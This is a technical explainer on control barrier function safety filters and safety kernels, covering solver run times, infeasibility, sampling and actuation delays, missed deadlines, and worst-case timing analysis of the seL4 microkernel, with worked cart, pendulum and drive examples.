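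*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives a simpler method for filters with one barrier constraint and a limit on each actuator. Suppose the cart has two equal brakes and needs a total deceleration of 1.5 m/s². An equal split, with 0.75 m/s² from each brake, minimizes the squared change to the command. If the front brake can deliver only 0.5 m/s², the algorithm fixes it at that limit and assigns the remaining 1 m/s² to the rear brake. An actuator that has reached its limit stays there for the rest of the calculation, so n actuators need at most n passes if the proposed command was within their limits. With 32 actuators, the method took about 0.06 ms in MATLAB, roughly a ninth of the time a general-purpose solver took. Like Wu's solver, it bounds the number of steps but not the execution time.

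Larger problems take longer to solve. Wabersich and colleagues simulated a chain of five inverted pendulums, with ten state variables and five inputs. Computing the safe set in advance took about a second. The quadratic program had 55 variables and took 3.4 ms to solve on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 ms. They also simulated the steering of a car at 30 km/h with a filter built on predictive control. Such a filter searches for a sequence of commands that keeps the machine within its limits and ends in a known safe set. This one looked 80 steps of 50 ms ahead and took 5.95 ms per step.

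Neither figure is a worst case. With a mean of 3.4 ms and a standard deviation of 1.7 ms, one step in sixteen could still take 10 ms or more. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Turpin-Aguayo, Freire and Nicotra, 2026) reports both the mean and the maximum times for filters on a simulated F-16. The fastest filter averaged 6.53 ms but reached 10.92 ms, so it would have missed a 10 ms deadline at least once. The slowest averaged 14.52 ms and reached 21.80 ms. Even these maxima are only the longest times observed in the simulation.

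The second method has engineers solve the quadratic program offline. If the dynamics and the limits are linear, the solution is linear within each of a finite number of regions. Engineers compute these regions and their formulas, and the kernel only has to find the right region and evaluate its formula. The filter that Wabersich and colleagues ran on an electric motor has 127 regions, so its running time can't exceed the time needed to check all 127. The formulas give the exact solution, so the guarantee is unchanged. This method suits machines with few state variables, such as the motor with its two currents.

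Some filters need only one closed formula. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) gives a test of whether such a formula is exact, and a finite search for the cases in which it isn't.

The third method replaces h with a neural network trained on values computed offline. For the car, Wabersich and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 2,048 neurons on a million samples. In every cycle, the filter evaluated the network for a grid of 128 steering commands, which took 5.47 ms. This is only slightly less than the exact filter's 5.95 ms, although the calculation needs no solver and its length doesn't depend on the state. The grid limits the method to machines with few inputs, since two inputs at the same resolution would need 16,384 candidates.

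The exact filter keeps the state inside the safe set, but the learned filter guarantees only that the state will approach a neighbourhood of that set. The size of this neighbourhood depends on the largest approximation error. Engineers therefore need a proven bound on that error over all relevant states, which a low average error on test data doesn't provide. Wabersich and colleagues suggest limiting how steeply the network's output can change and then checking its error on a fine grid of states.

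### When no command qualifies

A fast solver is no help if the quadratic program has no solution. This happens easily when the designer ignores the limits of the actuators. Suppose that the designer of the cart's filter had chosen h = d, so that a state is safe as long as the cart hasn't reached the wall. Then ḣ = −v, which doesn't contain u, so the barrier condition can't restrict the command. The usual solution is a high-order control barrier function, which applies the condition twice. The designer defines ψ = ḣ + k₁h and requires ψ̇ ≥ −k₂ψ, where k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. For the cart, this gives

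u ≤ k₁k₂d − (k₁ + k₂)v

With k₁ = k₂ = 2 per second, the filter requires a cart 1.3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s to brake at 2.8 m/s², but its brake guarantees only 2 m/s². The quadratic program therefore has no solution, even though the cart could stop 30 cm short of the wall. The filter would also accept a starting state in which the cart is 5 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, although it needs 25 m to stop from that speed.

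The best remedy is to build the actuators' limits into h. For the F-16 model, Turpin-Aguayo and colleagues predict the path the aircraft would follow if a backup controller took over now and steered it to steady flight. Their h is the smallest margin to any limit along that path. For the cart in the first example, the backup controller brakes fully, and the smallest distance to the wall along the predicted path is the spare distance, d − v²/(2b). The backup command always satisfies the condition on such an h, because following the predicted path can't reduce the smallest margin along it. The quadratic program therefore has a solution in every cycle, provided the machine starts in a state from which the backup works.

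This guarantee requires computing time, because the filter must check the limits at many points along the predicted path. Longer predictions let the simulated aircraft reach its target sooner, but beyond 0.2 s the improvement shrank while the computing time kept growing.

Constraints can also conflict. Suppose the cart has 10 cm of spare distance, so the wall constraint requires u ≤ −1, while a second cart follows so closely that braking harder than 0.5 m/s² would cause a collision. This adds the constraint u ≥ −0.5, and no value of u satisfies both. For linear machines with linear limits, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find such conflicts at the design stage. The method groups the constraints that act on the same combination of inputs and compares the largest lower bound with the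 smallest upper bound in each group. If the actuators can set these combinations independently, this comparison gives the exact set of states in which the filter has a solution. A linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably, then checks whether the whole operating region lies inside that set.

The designer can use the same calculation to choose the constants in the barrier conditions. Increasing the final constant, such as k₂ above, relaxes its constraint and may remove a conflict, but Mousavi and colleagues identify conflicts that no value of this constant can remove. The designer then has to change the operating region, the limits or the machine, for instance by keeping the second cart further back.

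If constraints can still conflict, the designer has to decide which one to relax. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the common remedy of slack variables, which allow a constraint to be violated but add a penalty for each violation to the quantity the filter minimises. In convex problems, a large enough penalty leaves the filter's command unchanged whenever the original constraints have a solution, so violations occur only when there is none. The designer of the two carts might allow slack on the distance to the second cart but not on the distance to the wall. The filter then always returns a command, but it no longer guarantees the relaxed constraint.

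The alternative is to detect that no solution exists and switch to a backup controller. In tests by Wu and colleagues on random problems with contradictory constraints, their solver identified every problem as unsolvable, while two widely used solvers missed some. Reducing the available braking in the cruise-control task from 0.4 to 0.375 times gravity left the optimisation problem without a solution, which the new solver also detected.

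A kernel must also tell whether a problem has no solution or the solver failed to find one. Autenrieb and colleagues ran 1,920 solvable problems through a general-purpose solver, which failed on seven. In all seven, the actuators had almost no capacity to spare, which is when a machine most needs a correct answer. Their method first calculates what the actuators could achieve at their limits and compares this with what the constraint requires. Rounding errors can still reverse a close comparison, so the researchers also propose a check that accepts a command only if the constraint holds for every possible rounding error. The result is a verified command, proof that none exists, or an unresolved case. A kernel would have to treat an unresolved case as a failure and use its backup.

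A disturbance can also push the machine out of the safe set, where the barrier condition requires h to rise. The cart can't raise h, because full braking only keeps its spare distance constant, so it needs a braking reserve to recover. If the designer computes h with a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² although the brake delivers 2 m/s², full braking at 2 m/s raises h at 0.67 m/s. Wabersich and colleagues prove a general version, in which the filter uses a slightly smaller safe set and brings the machine back if it leaves that set but stays within the original one. Their simulated pendulums started outside the smaller set and returned to it. The drawback is that the machine has a smaller safe set in normal operation.

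### Safe but stuck, or safe on paper

A filter can satisfy every constraint and still stop the machine permanently. For example, a robot may be driving towards a target on the other side of a wide wall. The network always commands motion straight towards the target, and the filter removes the part that points into the wall. The robot slides along the wall to the point nearest the target, where the filter removes the whole command and the robot stops. If someone pushes it sideways, it slides back. Control engineers call such a point an undesired equilibrium.

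Tuning α or s doesn't help, because h = 0 at the wall and the condition then rules out moving any closer, whatever their values. The fix has to come from outside the filter, for example from a route planner that proposes a way around the wall. The planner can remain untrusted, since a bad route can waste time but can't make the filter accept an unsafe command.

Hidden unstable dynamics are more dangerous, because h does not depend on the state of the part that fails. Suppose the cart has to balance an upright pole. If the pole leans towards the wall, the network has to accelerate the cart towards the wall to get back underneath it. Close to the wall, the filter blocks this, so the cart stops safely but the pole falls. The proof is still correct, but it covers only the cart's distance and speed.

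*When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this can happen. Near the boundary of the safe set, the filter lets the controller push only away from the boundary. Choi and colleagues prove, under some further assumptions, that the whole state stays bounded if these pushes are enough to stabilise the rest of the machine. The pole does not meet this condition, because accelerating away from the wall can right a pole that leans away from it but not one that leans towards it. They advise designers to check the condition for their chosen h and to stabilise the hidden part of the machine together with the barrier constraint. For the cart, the designer could include the angle of the pole in h, so that the filter slows the cart while there is still room to balance the pole.

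### Continuous proofs on sampled hardware

The proof with ḣ ≥ −αh assumes that the condition holds at every instant, but a digital kernel checks it only once per cycle and then holds the command. In the worked example, the filter allowed the cart to accelerate at 1 m/s². If the kernel holds this command for 0.1 s, the cart is then 1.095 m from the wall, moving at 2.1 m/s, and needs 1.1025 m to stop. It is 7.5 mm short of the room it needs and hits the wall at about 0.17 m/s, although the filter solved its quadratic program exactly.

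Autenrieb and colleagues simulated an aircraft in flight with a filter that ran every 10 ms and kept the angle of attack below 0.24 radians. Without the filter, the angle reached 0.412 radians. They too caution that this result covers the sampling instants but doesn't prove that the limit held between them.

One remedy is to use the discrete-time condition, which predicts the state at the end of the cycle. With s = 1, it limits the cart's acceleration to 0.93 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², and the cart can still stop. This condition also doesn't cover the moments between cycles, which need a separate argument like the one given earlier for the cart.

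The other remedy keeps the continuous condition but adds a margin. In a remark on implementation in *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety*, Malik (2026) suggests enlarging the safety margin by about LMΔt, where L is the most that h can change per unit of change in the state, M is the highest speed at which the state can change, and Δt is the cycle length. LMΔt is therefore an upper bound on the change in h between two checks. For the cart, the exact figure is the 42 cm calculated earlier for a kernel that checks only the present state. Shortening the cycle from 100 to 10 ms reduces this margin to about 4 cm, plus an allowance for any delay before the brake grips.

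## How much delay a machine can tolerate

A safety kernel's deadline should be based on the machine it protects. Until the correction arrives, a moving machine keeps travelling, a balancing machine falls further, and the current in a faulty motor keeps rising. The tolerable delay is how long the machine can go uncorrected before it uses up the available margin.

### Stopping before the wall

Suppose a hazard appears while the cart is moving at speed v, and the brake begins to act after the end-to-end reaction time τ. A coasting cart covers a distance of vτ in that time, so the distance it needs is

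vτ + v²/(2b)

At 2 m/s, with b = 2 m/s², braking takes 1 m. A reaction time of 10 ms adds 2 cm, and one of 100 ms adds 20 cm. Safety rules for the distance between people and machines rest on the same kind of sum. If the wall is at a distance d, the longest tolerable delay is the spare distance divided by the speed:

τ_max = (d − v²/(2b))/v

The cart 1.3 m from the wall has 30 cm to spare, so it can tolerate a 150 ms delay if it coasts. But the controller may accelerate the cart during the delay. If the cart accelerates at 2 m/s², a 100 ms delay uses up 42 cm, as calculated earlier, instead of the 20 cm it uses when coasting. The spare 30 cm would then last only 72 ms. A designer who doesn't trust the controller has to use the shorter time.

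Delay makes up a larger share of the stopping distance at lower speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance travelled during the delay grows only in proportion to it. At 0.2 m/s, the cart travels 2 cm during a 100 ms delay and needs 1 cm to brake. At 4 m/s, it travels 40 cm during the same delay and needs 4 m to brake.

Small delays also raise the impact speed more than their distances suggest. A 10 ms delay leaves the cart 2 cm short of the room it needs to stop, so it hits the wall at 0.28 m/s. A 100 ms delay leaves it 20 cm short, and it hits at 0.89 m/s. A tenth of the delay therefore produces almost a third of the impact speed.

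The reaction time ends when the brake starts to grip, but the brake may need longer to reach full force. If the force rises steadily over 100 ms, the cart at 2 m/s needs almost 10 cm more to stop. A designer has to add this distance separately.

### Balancing a pendulum

Braking doesn't make a balancing machine safe. A simple model is a weight on top of a light rod of length ℓ, with the foot of the rod hinged to a cart. If the rod leans at a small angle θ, gravity accelerates the fall:

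θ̈ = λ²θ, where λ = √(g/ℓ)

The angle alone doesn't show how hard it is to recover, because the rod may already be falling. The quantity e = θ + θ̇/λ takes account of both. Its rate of change is θ̇ + λθ, which equals λe, so without a correction it grows by the factor

exp(λτ)

For a rod 0.3 m long, λ is about 5.7 per second. A 10 ms delay multiplies the error by about 1.06, and a 100 ms delay by about 1.8. After a second without correction, the formula gives a factor of about 300, although the rod would have hit the cart long before then.

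With its acceleration limited to 2 m/s², the cart can right the rod from errors of up to 2/9.81 radians, or 11.7 degrees. Beyond that angle, the error keeps growing even at full acceleration. An error of 10 degrees at the start of the delay reaches 11.7 degrees after 27 ms, while an error of 5 degrees takes 148 ms. Each halving of the initial error adds 121 ms to the tolerable delay, so a machine that stays close to upright can tolerate much longer delays than one that already leans. Making the rod four times as long only doubles the tolerable delay.

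### Electric drives and other machines

An electric drive, the electronics that control the current in a motor, is much faster than either example, with a control cycle of a fraction of a millisecond. If a fault puts a voltage V across a coil with inductance L, the current rises at V/L. With 300 V and 1 millihenry, this is 300 amperes per millisecond. If the transistors can take another 50 amperes, the drive has 0.17 ms to switch them off, and a protection circuit that took 10 ms would act long after they had failed. A 10 ms kernel can supervise the motion of a machine, but faster circuits inside the drive have to protect against such a fault.

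The table compares the drive with four other machines. All figures are invented, and each distance is what remains after subtracting the braking distance. The moving machines keep a constant speed during the delay.

| Machine | Situation | Margin | Delay that uses up the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric drive | Current rising by 300 A per ms | 50 A | 0.17 ms |
| Drone | Flying towards a wall at 10 m/s | 20 cm | 20 ms |
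| Robot arm | Gripper moving towards a person at 1 m/s | 5 cm | 50 ms |
| Mobile robot | Driving towards a shelf at 2 m/s | 20 cm | 100 ms |
| Road vehicle | Driving towards a queue at 30 m/s | 3 m | 100 ms |

### Why a periodic check can react a full cycle late

A kernel that checks once per cycle can't notice a hazard between readings. If the hazard appears just after a reading, the kernel first sees it one cycle later. The worst-case reaction time is therefore

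τ = T + R + C + A

where T is the length of a cycle, R is the response time of the check, C is the communication time and A is the delay of the actuator. R has to be a worst-case value, which engineers establish by analysis and measurement.

If a kernel runs at 100 Hz, up to 10 ms may pass between the appearance of a hazard and the start of the next check. The kernel can therefore meet a 10 ms deadline in every cycle without guaranteeing a reaction within 10 ms of the hazard. If the sensor has its own cycle, the designer has to add that delay too, which can be 100 ms for a lidar that completes ten scans a second.

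Some designers delay the command on purpose. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* describes Logical Execution Time, in which the controller always applies its result at the start of the next cycle, even if the calculation finishes early. This removes the jitter caused by varying calculation times, so engineers can design for one fixed delay. But the response time R becomes a full cycle, and the worst-case reaction time rises to 2T + C + A.

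Without this scheme, the old command acts for the first part of a cycle and the new one for the rest. Suppose the cart's cycle lasts 100 ms, and the kernel replaces full acceleration with full braking after 40 ms. The cart gains 8 cm/s before the change and loses 12 cm/s after it, so its speed falls by only 4 cm/s in that cycle. It would have fallen by 20 cm/s if the brake had acted from the start.

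### Two budgets for 10 ms

A budget assigns a worst-case time to each part of the chain. In the invented example below, kernel A runs on an ordinary microcontroller at 500 Hz and stops the machine by reversing the motor's torque. Kernel B runs on a programmable chip at 200 Hz and stops it with a mechanical brake.

| Part | Kernel A | Kernel B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor produces and delivers a reading | 1 ms | 1 ms |
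| Reading waits for the next cycle | 2 ms | 5 ms |
| Kernel completes its check | 0.5 ms | 0.005 ms |
| Override travels to the actuator | 1 ms | 2 ms |
| Actuator begins to slow the machine | 4 ms | 20 ms |
| Whole chain | 8.5 ms | 28.005 ms |

Kernel A responds in 8.5 ms, within the 10 ms limit. Kernel B completes its check in 5 microseconds, a hundred times faster than Kernel A, yet its total response takes more than three times as long. Running Kernel B at 1,000 Hz would save 4 ms, but no change to the kernel could bring the total below 10 ms because the brake alone takes 20 ms.

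Kernel B fails a 10 ms specification but may still be fast enough for the cart. If the cart is moving at 2 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout the 28 ms, it loses about 11 cm of its 30 cm of spare distance and stops before the wall. Both kernels would be far too slow for an electric drive with the fault described above.

### Reported delays in robots and vehicles

Published times range from microseconds to a second, partly because they cover different parts of the chain. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) gives three figures from earlier work. The table lists them with two measurements from the experiments described earlier.

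| Machine | Reported time | Part of the chain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rover | 10 microseconds or less in over 99% of round trips | One message between two software domains and its reply | *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* |
| Robots in general | Milliseconds | Sensing, feedback and actuation, without a breakdown | Molnar and colleagues |
| Wheeled delivery robot | 50 ms cycle, plus at most 4.13 ms observed for the decision | Waiting and computing, without the motors | Jäger and colleagues |
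| Automated vehicles | A few tenths of a second | Sensing, feedback and actuation, without a breakdown | Molnar and colleagues |
| Passenger cars | 0.5 to 1 second | Powertrain, from the acceleration command to its effect | Molnar and colleagues |

Molnar and colleagues cite the same earlier work for both kinds of road vehicle, yet the two ranges barely overlap, so their figures are useful only as orders of magnitude. Even so, they show that the powertrain accounts for much of the delay in a car. At 30 m/s, a car travels 15 to 30 m during a powertrain delay of 0.5 to 1 second, but only 30 cm in the 10 ms that a faster kernel might save. On the delivery robot, waiting for the next cycle can take twelve times as long as the slowest decision that Jäger and colleagues observed.

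### Predicting the state forward

The proofs in the previous sections apply to commands that take effect at once. If a command takes effect after a delay τ, the kernel should check it against the state the machine will be in by then. Molnar and colleagues do this with a predictor. The kernel stores the commands it has sent during the last τ, which have not yet taken effect, and uses them to simulate the machine forward from its present state. It then applies the barrier condition to the predicted state.

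The proof for a machine without delay still works because the predicted state follows the same equations. This also requires the machine to stay safe during the first τ, before the kernel's commands can take effect.

For the cart, suppose the delay is 100 ms and every command sent but not yet in effect is to coast. The cart is 1.3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, so it will be 1.1 m from the wall when the new command takes effect. By then, the spare distance h will have fallen from 30 to 10 cm. With α = 10 per second, the barrier condition becomes −2 − u ≥ −1, or u ≤ −1. A filter with a predictor therefore makes the cart brake at 1 m/s² or more, while a filter that ignored the delay would let it accelerate at up to 1 m/s².

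Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, simulated a car with an input delay of 1.2 seconds approaching a slower vehicle. The car started 105 m behind at 20 m/s, and the other vehicle drove at a constant 14 m/s. A filter that ignored the delay braked too late, and the car broke both its distance limit and its acceleration limit. With a predictor, the car's speed and distance matched those of a car without delay, and the acceleration commands were the same but issued earlier.

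This result depends on a perfect model and a known delay. When the predictor assumed 0.6 seconds instead of 1.2, the car broke the distance limit again. Kiss and colleagues restored safety by adding a margin that grows as the car approaches the limit. They also warn that the margin can make the distance limit conflict with the acceleration limit, so the designer has to recheck that the quadratic program always has a solution.

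The surroundings are harder to predict than the machine. Molnar and colleagues simulated a car following another vehicle with a delay of one second, using a predictor that treated the other vehicle's speed as constant. The car remained safe until the vehicle ahead braked. If that vehicle can change its speed by at most a per second, a prediction over a delay τ can be wrong by up to aτ in speed and ½aτ² in position. With a = 2.5 m/s², a delay of one second gives errors of up to 2.5 m/s and 1.25 m. When the researchers allowed for these errors, the car remained safe but kept slightly further back than necessary. With a delay of 10 ms, the errors would be at most 2.5 cm/s and about 0.1 mm, which is almost negligible.

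A designer who doesn't know the delay can also use a longer prediction. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, propose a filter that predicts the state after holding each new command for several cycles, then checks that state. In their simulation of a simple moving mass with a one-cycle delay, the mass stayed within its limits when the prediction was longer than the delay. *Minimizing Conservatism in Safety-Critical Control for Input-Delayed Systems via Adaptive Delay Estimation* (2024) instead proposes estimating the delay during operation. The kernel then needs a margin only for the error in the estimate.

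### Shrinking the safe set

A kernel doesn't need the prediction if it keeps more distance from the edge of the safe set. The margin Malik suggests for the time between two checks also covers a delay if the delay τ replaces the cycle length. For the cart at 2 m/s with a delay of 100 ms, this margin is again 42 cm.

This margin costs performance even when there is no hazard. Suppose that the cart's sensor can see only 1 m ahead. If the cart coasts during the delay, the highest speed from which it can stop within that distance is

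v = b(√(τ² + 2d/b) − τ)

A cart that brakes at 2 m/s² and must stop within 1 m can travel at up to 2 m/s if braking starts without delay. The limit falls to 1.98 m/s with a delay of 10 ms, 1.81 m/s with 100 ms, and 1.24 m/s with 500 ms. A 10 ms delay therefore lowers the limit by 1%, and few designers would spend much to recover that.

A better calculation can reduce the margin without faster hardware. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, study the margin that a kernel needs because it acts only once per cycle. Basic methods make the safe set shrink in proportion to the cycle length. Breeden and colleagues instead limit how quickly the rate of change of h can itself change. If this limit is η, their condition for the cart is

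ḣ ≥ −γh/T + ½ηT

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The cart has η = 4 m/s². With T = 0.1 s and γ = 1, the filter allows the cart 1.3 m from the wall to accelerate at up to 0.8 m/s². The condition without the extra term allowed 1 m/s² and led to a collision, while an exact prediction allowed 0.93 m/s². The new condition gives up the last 2 cm of spare distance, where it requires h to rise although the cart's brake can only keep it constant. The kernel has to use full braking there. Since this strip shrinks with the square of the cycle length, a cycle of 10 ms would reduce it to 0.2 mm.

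The kernel's own calculation causes a delay as well. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, consider a filter that needs up to c seconds to find a command, during which the old command remains in force. They require every new command to satisfy the barrier condition with an amount δ to spare. This reserve has to cover two losses. It shrinks by up to bc while the kernel calculates the command, where b here is a rate and not the cart's deceleration. After the command takes effect, it shrinks by up to ac while the kernel calculates the next one. The design therefore needs

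(a + b)c < δ < δ_max

plus a small allowance. Here δ_max is the largest reserve that some command can provide in every safe state. If c exceeds δ_max/(a + b), no choice of δ satisfies the condition and the proof fails.

When the cart's spare distance is zero, full braking only just satisfies the barrier condition, so δ_max is zero and the proof allows no time for calculation. To allow any, the designer would need at least the kind of braking reserve described earlier. In a simulated spacecraft approach, the filter by Ogri and colleagues kept the spacecraft safe with fewer calculations than a filter that ran at fixed intervals and allowed for the same delay.

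Performance may set a stricter limit than safety. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines the maximum admissible delay of a control task as the largest delay that keeps a measure of control cost below a threshold. A robot arm might remain safe with a delay of 50 ms but follow its path too loosely to weld a seam.

### What a missed deadline does

When a kernel misses a deadline, its correction arrives at least one cycle later. With 10 ms cycles, one miss means the cart needs 2 cm more room if it is coasting at 2 m/s and about 4 cm more if it is accelerating. The same miss increases the pendulum's error by 6%. A machine can tolerate a miss if its designer allowed for it in the margin.

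The consequences also depend on what the actuators receive during the delay. Xu and colleagues distinguish two common policies. Hold keeps the last command in force, and Zero sets the command to zero. Neither is safe for every machine. Hold may keep the cart accelerating towards the wall. Zero lets the cart coast towards it, and a drone falls if Zero cuts power to its rotors. A safety kernel can instead send a command from its backup controller or, in Black-Box Simplex, from its stored plan. The timer that detects the late check and the code that sends this command must then meet their own deadlines every time.

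The designer also has to decide what happens to the late calculation. The processor can finish it and skip the next one, but the resulting command is based on an old reading. It can instead stop the calculation and start again with new data, but if every calculation takes too long, the kernel never produces a result.

Limiting the percentage of missed deadlines does little to ensure safety. For a kernel, the number of consecutive misses is usually the more important limit. One kernel might meet at least 9 of any 10 consecutive deadlines, and another at least 90 of any 100. Both may miss 10%, but the second can miss ten in a row. With cycles of 10 ms, ten misses in a row can make the accelerating cart travel 42 cm farther and multiply the pendulum's error by 1.8. The first kernel never misses two in a row, so each miss adds only about 4 cm or multiplies the error by 1.06, and the next check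 can correct the error.

Xu and colleagues argue that engineers should measure how far missed deadlines push a machine from its intended path, because a stable machine may still swerve out of its lane before it recovers. A miss that may have almost no effect during steady driving could be dangerous in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. Engineers can't test every pattern of met and missed deadlines, since there are more than 10³⁰ possible patterns over 100 cycles.

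The researchers instead calculate upper bounds on the deviation in three ways. The simplest assumes that any cycle can be late, whatever happened before. A more precise method tracks how many deadlines the controller has just missed, which excludes patterns that break the rule on missed deadlines. The third examines every permitted pattern over a few cycles, encloses the resulting states in a larger set, and repeats the process from that set. All three overestimate the deviation, so a machine is safe within the model if its calculated deviation is acceptable. But the model is linear and covers a limited period, and the bounds assume that the processor never misses more deadlines than the rule allows.

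## Establishing the worst-case response time by analysis and by measurement

A delay budget needs a worst-case value for R, the response time of the kernel's check. The longest observed time is only a lower limit on that value. Static analysis gives an upper limit by calculating the time from the program and a model of the processor, without running the program. *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (Blackham, Shi and colleagues, 2011) warns against relying on measurement alone, citing measured "upper bounds" for RTLinux, a real-time version of Linux, that later work had shown to be invalid.

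### From program code to a time bound

Suppose the carriage can also reverse, and its kernel runs the following invented check on a 100 MHz processor.

| Part of the check | Forwards | In reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors | 100 cycles | 100 cycles |
| Calculate the braking distance | 300 cycles | 50 cycles |
| Compare it with one barrier | 40 cycles | 40 cycles |
| Prepare the brake command | 60 cycles | 400 cycles |
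| Send the result | 50 cycles | 50 cycles |

The analysis then runs in six steps:

1. A tool reads the binary, the machine code that the processor executes. The source code is a poor guide to timing because the compiler moves, merges and copies parts of it.
2. The tool divides the binary into basic blocks, which are stretches of code without branches, and connects them in a control-flow graph that shows every possible jump.
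3. Engineers or a second tool supply a maximum number of repetitions for each loop. Here the check compares the braking distance with at most ten barriers.
4. A model of the processor gives the longest time for each block.
5. An optimisation program finds the longest path through the graph.
6. Engineers or a second tool rule out paths that can't occur, and the optimisation program runs again.

The optimisation problem in step 5 is to

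maximise Σ cᵢxᵢ

where cᵢ is the longest time of block i and xᵢ is the number of times the block runs. Linear constraints describe the graph. For example, the check must calculate the braking distance exactly once, by one formula or the other, and the comparison runs at most ten times.

The first answer for this check is 100 + 300 + 10 × 40 + 400 + 50 = 1,250 cycles, or 12.5 microseconds. But this path combines the forward formula with the reverse command, and the carriage can't move both ways at once. With a constraint that rules out this combination, the longest path is the reverse one, at 1,000 cycles, or 10 microseconds.

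If the engineers overlook an impossible path, the bound is higher than necessary but still safe. However, if they set a loop limit too low or exclude a path that can occur, the bound may be below the true worst case. No algorithm can find the limits of all loops in all programs, and a binary lacks much of the information that would help. For example, a tool often can't determine from the binary alone whether two pointers refer to the same place in memory, according to *WCET*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind much of this work.

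The processor model can affect the bound even more. Most processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than the main one. Suppose each comparison takes 40 cycles only if the barrier's position is in the cache, and fetching it from main memory adds 100 cycles. If the tool can't prove that the data are in the cache, it has to add 100 cycles to each of the ten comparisons, and the bound doubles to 2,000 cycles.

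### Waiting for other tasks

The result so far is a WCET, which leaves out the time that the check spends waiting. Many real-time systems use fixed priorities, so the processor always runs the most urgent task that is ready and interrupts a less urgent one if necessary. The worst-case response time Rᵢ of task i is then the smallest solution of

Rᵢ = Cᵢ + Σⱼ ⌈Rᵢ/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ

where Cᵢ is the task's own WCET and the sum covers every task j with a higher priority. Tⱼ is the period of task j, and the brackets mean rounding up, so ⌈Rᵢ/Tⱼ⌉ is the number of times that task j can delay task i. Because Rᵢ appears on both sides, engineers start with Rᵢ = Cᵢ and recalculate until the value stops changing.

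Suppose three tasks share a processor, in order of priority:

| Task | Period | WCET | Worst-case response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 2 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Sensor processing | 4 ms | 1 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Safety check | 10 ms | 1 ms | 3 ms |

Motor control never waits for the other tasks. Sensor processing waits for motor control once, so its worst-case response time is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 ms. For the safety check, the first recalculation gives 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 ms. Motor control starts again after 2 ms, so the next recalculation gives 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 3 ms. Another recalculation gives the same result, so the safety check's worst-case response time is 3 ms.

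The safety check therefore needs 1 ms of processor time but can take up to 3 ms to respond. If the designer gives it the highest priority, it always responds within 1 ms. Motor control then responds within 1.5 ms and sensor processing within 3 ms, so both still finish within their periods.

This equation holds only if each task stays within its WCET and finishes before its next period begins. If a task more urgent than the safety check contains untrusted code and gets stuck in a loop, the check never runs. The equation also omits the time a more urgent task may spend waiting for a less urgent one, for example when the less urgent task makes a system call that the processor has to complete before it does anything else. Engineers add the longest such delay to the right-hand side as a blocking time. To find that delay, they have to analyse the operating system itself.

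### The bounds for seL4

The best-documented analysis of this kind is of seL4, the formally verified operating-system kernel mentioned in the first section. seL4 keeps programs apart and decides which one runs, so a safety kernel could run on it next to an untrusted controller. It is not itself a safety kernel, because it doesn't check commands to actuators. Its proofs established that the code meets its specification, but not how long the code takes to run.

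seL4 ignores interrupts, the signals by which devices demand attention, while its own code is running. This made the proofs easier, but an urgent signal has to wait until the current operation ends or reaches a preemption point, where the code looks for waiting interrupts. The blocking time therefore depends on the longest stretch between such points.

Blackham, Shi and colleagues analysed about 8,700 lines of C code with 56 loops, whose iteration limits they entered by hand. A function's running time can depend on where it is called from, because the cache contents differ. The tool therefore made a copy of each function for every place that calls it, which turned 2,384 basic blocks into about 400,000. Solving the resulting optimisation problem took about four hours. The first estimate was over 20 ms, but it was for a path that could never occur. The researchers excluded such paths by hand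 until they reached one that could occur, in which seL4 deletes an object that manages up to 1,024 address spaces.

On an 800 MHz processor, the longest operation took at most 1.635 ms and delivering the interrupt took at most 0.105 ms, which gives a guaranteed response within 1.74 ms. This guarantee holds for any software on the machine. If the designer controls all the software and allows only messages and scheduling, the guaranteed response time falls to 0.492 ms. In the three-task example, motor control runs every 2 ms and needs 0.5 ms of processor time. With a blocking time of 1.74 ms, it could take 2.24 ms and miss its deadline, but with 0.492 ms it would finish within 1 ms.

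The analysis also exposed a design choice that improved average speed but made the worst case slower. When a task had to wait for a message, seL4 left it in the queue of tasks ready to run, because the message usually arrived before the scheduler next checked the queue. In the worst case, however, the scheduler had to remove many waiting tasks before it found one that could run. The researchers replaced this scheme before they calculated the bounds above.

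In a further paper, *Improving Interrupt Response Time in a Verifiable Protected Microkernel*, Blackham, Shi and Heiser (2012) added preemption points to seL4 and changed several data structures. On a 532 MHz processor, this reduced the bound for the longest operation from 3,851 to 332 microseconds. The changes also affected the existing proofs. For example, the new version checks for interrupts after creating each object in a batch, so the proofs have to cover a half-finished batch. The researchers estimated the work of re-verifying this one change at about nine person-months.

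Making seL4 interruptible everywhere would shorten the wait further, but nobody could yet verify such a kernel. The gain might also be modest. In *To Preempt or Not To Preempt, That Is the Question*, Blackham, Tang and Heiser (2012) found that a kernel without full interruptibility can respond within twice the time of a fully interruptible one.

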